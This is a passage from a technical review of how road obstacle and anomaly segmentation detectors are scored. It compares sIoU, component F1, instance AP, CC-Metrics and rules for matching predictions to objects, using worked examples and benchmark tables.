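The ensemble is a more extreme case. On the 30 validation images of RoadObstacle21, it has the third-highest mean PPV of 11 detectors (57.9 percent) but misses 42 of the 45 obstacles. Since 57.9 percent is 11/19, its masks probably contain 19 components in total, 11 entirely on obstacles and 8 entirely on road. The 11 correct components cover only three obstacles well enough to count as detections.

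The problem is visible in mean sIoU and component F1, where the ensemble scores below 5 percent on both. The number of false components per image measures more directly how often a detector predicts anomalies that aren't there.

### A shift of one pixel

Small obstacles lose much of their overlap when the predicted mask is slightly out of place. The smallest obstacle in RoadObstacle21 has 18 pixels. Suppose it is 3 pixels high and 6 wide, and the predicted mask has the right shape but sits one pixel too low. The two share 12 pixels and together cover 24, so sIoU is 0.50. If the mask is also one pixel too far right, sIoU drops to 0.38.

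The table shows how that diagonal shift affects obstacles of different sizes. Instance AP, which *OoDIS* uses to score individual objects, has stricter thresholds than component F1.

| Obstacle in pixels | Overlap after the shift | Thresholds passed in component F1 (0.25 to 0.75) | Thresholds passed in instance AP (0.50 to 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 6 | 0.38 | 3 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| 10 × 10 | 0.68 | 9 of 11 | 4 of 10 |
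| 30 × 30 | 0.88 | 11 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| 100 × 100 | 0.96 | 11 of 11 | 10 of 10 |

A human annotator can easily be off by one pixel, and that error affects a larger share of a small obstacle, so even a perfect detector could score lower on small obstacles. This effect may also explain some of the rise in mean sIoU with obstacle size that Chan and colleagues measured. Their count of obstacles with no marked pixel is much less sensitive to it.

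IoU is even more sensitive to small shifts when objects are thin. In *From Formulas to Protocols*, Pang and Zhao (2026) shifted thin lines in 300 synthetic masks. Mean IoU was 0.50 after a shift of one pixel and 0 after three or six. The Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a boundary point of one mask to the nearest boundary point of the other, was 1, 3 and 6 pixels, matching the size of each shift. But a single false pixel away from an otherwise perfect mask raised the Hausdorff distance to 64 pixels on average, while IoU stayed at 1.00 after rounding.

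### Touching objects

When objects touch in the annotation, component metrics can leave a missed object uncounted. Suppose ten sheep of equal size form one true component and the mask covers eight of them. The sIoU is 0.80, so the component counts as found at every τ and the two uncovered sheep are not counted as misses. Within a component, the score depends on area, as it does in pixel-level metrics, so missing a lamb beside a cow barely lowers it.

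*OoDIS* shows how often this could happen. It labels every object separately, which raises the count for RoadAnomaly21 from 262 components to 739 instances in the same 100 images. Some scenes contain a flock of several dozen sheep.

For RoadObstacle21, the count rose from 388 to 557, but part of that rise probably comes from additional images. Chan and colleagues counted 388 components in 327 images, whereas *OoDIS* uses 412 images. The difference of 85 equals the number of night and bad-weather images that Chan and colleagues kept in a separate track. The count per image rose only from 1.2 to 1.4, so merging is mainly a problem on RoadAnomaly21.

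### Should a detector have to separate objects?

Chan and colleagues score regions, but *OoDIS* rejects sIoU because the metric groups anomalies together, and argues that separating objects gives context about how a scene may change. OoDIS's *Leaderboard* lists planning and object tracking as the tasks that need this information. Neither group tests its claim on a planner or a tracker.

Whether a single merged mask is enough depends on what the car does with it. It is enough for emergency braking, whether the obstacle is a pile of lost cargo or a group of deer. It is also enough for tracking the cargo, because the pieces will not move in different directions. But one deer may step into the lane while the others stay on the verge, and a tracker given one merged mask could easily misread that movement.

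The instance labels would also allow a compromise in which each sheep is its own ground-truth component. sIoU would then count eight sheep as found and two as missed, even if the detector merged the eight into one region. Because the test labels are private, only the organisers could compute this score for the test set.

### How instance AP works

Instance AP scores a list of predicted objects, each with a mask and a confidence. For one IoU threshold *t*, the calculation has three steps:

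1. Sort the predictions from most to least confident.
2. Count a prediction as correct if its IoU with a true object that has no match yet exceeds *t*, and as false otherwise.
3. Compute precision and recall after each prediction, and take the area under the resulting curve.

AP50 is this area at *t* = 50 percent, and instance AP is its average over *t* = 50, 55, ..., 95 percent. AUPRC is the area under the same kind of curve, made by ranking pixels instead of objects.

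*OoDIS* adds average recall (AR) and predictions per frame. AR is the share of true objects found when only the *k* most confident predictions count, averaged over the IoU thresholds. Predictions per frame is the average number of predicted objects in an image.

In the toy image with the tyre, the box and the manhole cover, the tyre's mask has an IoU of 0.73, which passes five of the ten thresholds. The detector misses the box, so it can find at most half the objects. The result then depends on its confidence in the hallucination:

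| | More confident in the tyre | More confident in the manhole cover |
|---|---|---|
| AP50 | 50% | 25% |
| Instance AP | 25% | 12.5% |
| Average recall, one prediction | 25% | 0% |
| Predictions per frame | 2 | 2 |

When the tyre ranks first, the hallucination does not lower the score, and neither would a hundred more with lower confidence than the tyre. False patches that score below the real obstacles do not lower AUPRC either. *OoDIS* reports the number of predictions per frame to reveal detectors that produce too many.

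The five-fragment prediction has a component F1 of 100 percent, but its instance AP, AP50 and average recall are all 0, because each of the five fragments in a frame counts as a separate prediction with an IoU of 0.16. If the same 800 pixels formed one mask, its IoU would be 0.80 and instance AP would be 60 percent. Instance AP doesn't solve the problem of loose masks either, because its lowest threshold is twice that of component F1.

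### Results on individual objects

*OoDIS* compared three methods. UGainS uses RbA to find suspicious regions, picks points spread across them and prompts SAM to outline an object at each point. Mask2Anomaly groups its anomaly scores into connected components and discards those that overlap known classes. U3HS clusters learned features in uncertain regions.

Delić and colleagues added their detector SAFe in 2026. They list results for each dataset, and the overall figure for SAFe below is the average of these results weighted by number of images, as in *OoDIS*.

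| Instance AP | UGainS | Mask2Anomaly | SAFe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 27.1% | 11.7% | 32.6% |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 11.4% | 4.8% | 17.7% |
| RoadObstacle21 | 27.2% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| All images | 25.2% | 13.7% | 35.5% |
| Objects under 1,000 pixels | 8.5% | 1.3% | not reported |
| Objects of 1,000 to 10,000 pixels | 34.4% | 30.3% | not reported |
| Objects over 10,000 pixels | 17.4% | 32.2% | not reported |

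UGainS scores almost twice as high as Mask2Anomaly overall, but Mask2Anomaly scores much higher on objects over 10,000 pixels. One possible reason is that SAM may outline only part of a large object, such as the wheel of a carriage, when prompted with a single point on it. Someone who used the overall score to choose a detector for large animals close to the car would pick the wrong one.

The overall score also gives little weight to crowded scenes. RoadAnomaly21 contains 43 percent of the objects (739 of 1,735) but only 13 percent of the images. Weighting the datasets by objects instead would lower UGainS's score to about 20 percent and Mask2Anomaly's to about 11 percent.

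U3HS has an instance AP of only 0.2 percent, although it finds the anomalous objects in the example images. Its outlines are poor, and detections with poor outlines add almost nothing to instance AP, but a rough location could still be useful as a warning.

The figures for average recall and predictions per frame come from a test with bounding boxes instead of masks. UGainS outputs an average of 12.4 predictions per frame for 2.2 objects, so at least ten are surplus on average. *OoDIS* deliberately used low confidence thresholds to get many predictions, so this surplus isn't the false alarm rate of a finished system.

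With up to 100 predictions per image, UGainS has an average recall of 41.5 percent. Average recall is weak evidence for the conclusion in *OoDIS* that the methods overlook most objects, because a box with an IoU of 0.72 counts as missed at half of the thresholds even though the detector found the object.

SAFe starts from connected components and uses SAM3, a newer version of SAM, to split them:

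1. It selects the SAM3 mask that best matches the component, if their IoU is at least 0.5.
2. It then adds further masks, as long as each accounts for at least 10 percent of the component's uncovered area.
3. It uses the average anomaly score inside each mask as that object's confidence.

The 10 percent rule could cause problems in a large flock, where each sheep covers less than a tenth of the component. This may partly explain why SAFe's score on RoadAnomaly21 is less than half its score on RoadObstacle21. SAFe also takes 7.7 seconds per image, three quarters of it for the SAM3 step, which is far too slow for a moving car. Delić and colleagues don't report predictions per frame, so readers can infer little about how often SAFe hallucinates from the size of its lead.

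### Detection rate and false alarms per frame

A simpler alternative, similar to the plots in *Lost and Found*, is to report the detection rate (the share of true obstacles that the detector finds) alongside the number of false alarms per frame. Changing the pixel threshold δ traces a curve, and a developer can read off the detection rate at whatever number of false alarms is acceptable for the car.

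The counts from Chan and colleagues give one point on that curve for each detector. These are the points for RoadObstacle21 at τ = 0.25:

| Detector | Detection rate | False components per image |
|---|---|---|
| Maximized entropy | 65% | 0.5 |
| SynBoost | 66% | 1.1 |
| Embedding density | 63% | 33.6 |

All three detectors find about the same share of obstacles, so the comparison depends on their false alarms. Reporting detection rate and false alarms together also avoids the problem with mean PPV, because a detector that marks almost nothing has a low detection rate.

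Loose masks, small shifts and touching objects still cause problems because evaluators must choose how much overlap counts as a detection. The rate of false components per frame also differs from the rate of braking events. At ten frames per second, 0.5 false components per frame means five per second, but all five may come from the same manhole cover.

### Scoring the area around each obstacle

Medical imaging has a similar problem, because a small tumour can matter as much as a large one. In 2025, Jaus, Seibold and colleagues, in *Every Component Counts*, proposed CC-Metrics, which give every true component equal weight without an overlap threshold. The method assigns each pixel to the nearest true component, computes an ordinary metric inside each of the resulting regions, and averages the results. With the Dice coefficient, the score in a region is

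Dice = 2 × overlap / (predicted area + true area)

In an illustration with three tumours, a prediction scores a Dice coefficient of 98 percent over the whole image but averages 66 percent over the regions, about the score for two perfect detections and one complete miss. Jaus and colleagues also tested four segmentation models on body scans with an average of ten tumours each. UNETR scored higher than DynUNet on ordinary Dice, 41.6 to 33.5 percent, but lower on the per-component version, 28.0 to 30.5 percent. On scans with about two tumours each, the two scores almost always differed by no more than 0.1 points.

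This would help with loose masks. The 500-pixel prediction around the 100-pixel obstacle would have a Dice coefficient of 33 percent instead of counting as two errors. Panoptic quality, which multiplies an object-level F1 by the average IoU of the matched objects, has drawn a related criticism from Jaus and colleagues because it can rise when a poor prediction is removed.

The main weakness of CC-Metrics for road scenes is how it scores hallucinations. In the toy image, the tyre has a Dice coefficient of 85 percent and the missed box has 0, so the average is 42 percent. If the hallucinated manhole cover is nearest to the tyre, the average falls to 36 percent. If it is nearest to the box, the average stays at 42 percent, because the box's region already scores 0. An image of an empty road has no regions, so the method gives no score for false alarms there.

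Perspective is another problem. Jaus and colleagues intend the method for images in which the real distance between neighbouring pixels is constant, such as CT scans and satellite photographs. In a road image, ten pixels can span a few centimetres near the bonnet and many metres near the horizon, so the nearest obstacle in the image may not be the nearest on the road.

### Matching fragments and merged masks

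Component F1 and instance AP disagree partly because they match predictions to objects differently. *Redefining Instance Matching* (Großkopf, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) defines several matching rules that a benchmark could choose between. In every rule, a prediction and an object can match only if their IoU exceeds a threshold. The table applies the rules, with a threshold of 0.1, to the two earlier examples: the obstacle in five fragments, and the single mask over two obstacles, which has an IoU of 0.40 with each.

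| Rule | Five fragments on one obstacle | One mask over two obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | 1 found, 4 false | 1 found, 1 missed |
| Many predictions to one object | 1 found, 0 false | 1 found, 1 missed |
| One prediction to many objects | 1 found, 4 false | 2 found |
| sIoU and PPV, for comparison | 1 found, 0 false | 2 found |

Großkopf and colleagues leave out many-to-many matching because it obscures which prediction caused which error. sIoU comes close to this kind of matching. It tolerates both fragments and merged masks, so a good score doesn't show whether the detector separated the objects correctly.

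Allowing many predictions to match one object solves the fragment problem only at low thresholds. At a threshold of 0.2, none of the five fragments qualifies as a match, so the obstacle counts as missed even though the fragments together cover 80 percent of it. sIoU avoids this by combining the fragments before applying a threshold.

The choice of rule made little difference in their tests on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. For four segmentation models and a threshold of 0.1, allowing several predictions per object raised panoptic quality on countable objects by 0.8 to 1.8 points. However, those models were trained on the classes they had to segment, and anomaly detectors may produce many more fragments.

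Pang and Zhao show how harsh one-to-one matching can be when masks merge. They scored predictions for images with two targets, requiring an IoU above 0.5 for a match:

| Prediction | Pixel IoU | Object-level F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both targets perfect | 1.00 | 100% |
| Both targets perfect, but a one-pixel-wide bridge joins them | 0.99 | 0% |
| One target cut in two by a one-pixel gap | 0.98 | 40% |
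| One target missing completely | 0.50 | 67% |

Missing an entire target scores better on this metric than joining two perfect masks with a thin bridge. Instance AP would have the same problem with two objects of equal size, because the joined mask has an IoU of just under 0.5 with each. Under sIoU, both objects would count as found. This strongly supports Chan and colleagues' choice of sIoU, at least when the question is whether the detector noticed the obstacles.

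### Building a metric from its parts

Pang and Zhao's main proposal is to describe any segmentation metric by five choices. The table shows how mean component F1 fits this scheme.

| Choice | Mean component F1 |
|---|---|
| How to represent the prediction | a mask at one pixel threshold δ |
| What to extract from it | connected components |
| How to match predictions and targets | any shared pixel |
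| How to compute the score | sIoU and PPV, then F1 from the counts |
| How to report it | the average over eleven values of τ |

Listing the choices makes it easier to trace differences between publications. For example, the two published F1 scores for maximized entropy on RoadObstacle21 probably differ because of the last two choices.

The scheme also helps with designing new metrics. To demonstrate this, Pang and Zhao built a metric that divides the image into regions around each target, as CC-Metrics do, and computes IoU from the raw scores at ten resolutions. At coarse resolutions, a mask that narrowly misses its target still overlaps it. In their tests, predictions that missed by 3 pixels scored 0.66 and those that missed by 24 pixels scored 0.32, while ordinary IoU was 0 for both. A prediction that left out a small target scored 0.50, while one that spread the same number of wrong pixels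 over both targets scored 0.88.

The new metric reacts only weakly to hallucinations. When the false area grew from a quarter of the target area to the full target area, ordinary IoU fell from 0.80 to 0.50, while the new score fell from 0.66 to 0.62. Pang and Zhao also derived the tests from the same requirements as the metric and used synthetic shapes, so the results don't show how the metric would rank detectors on real roads.
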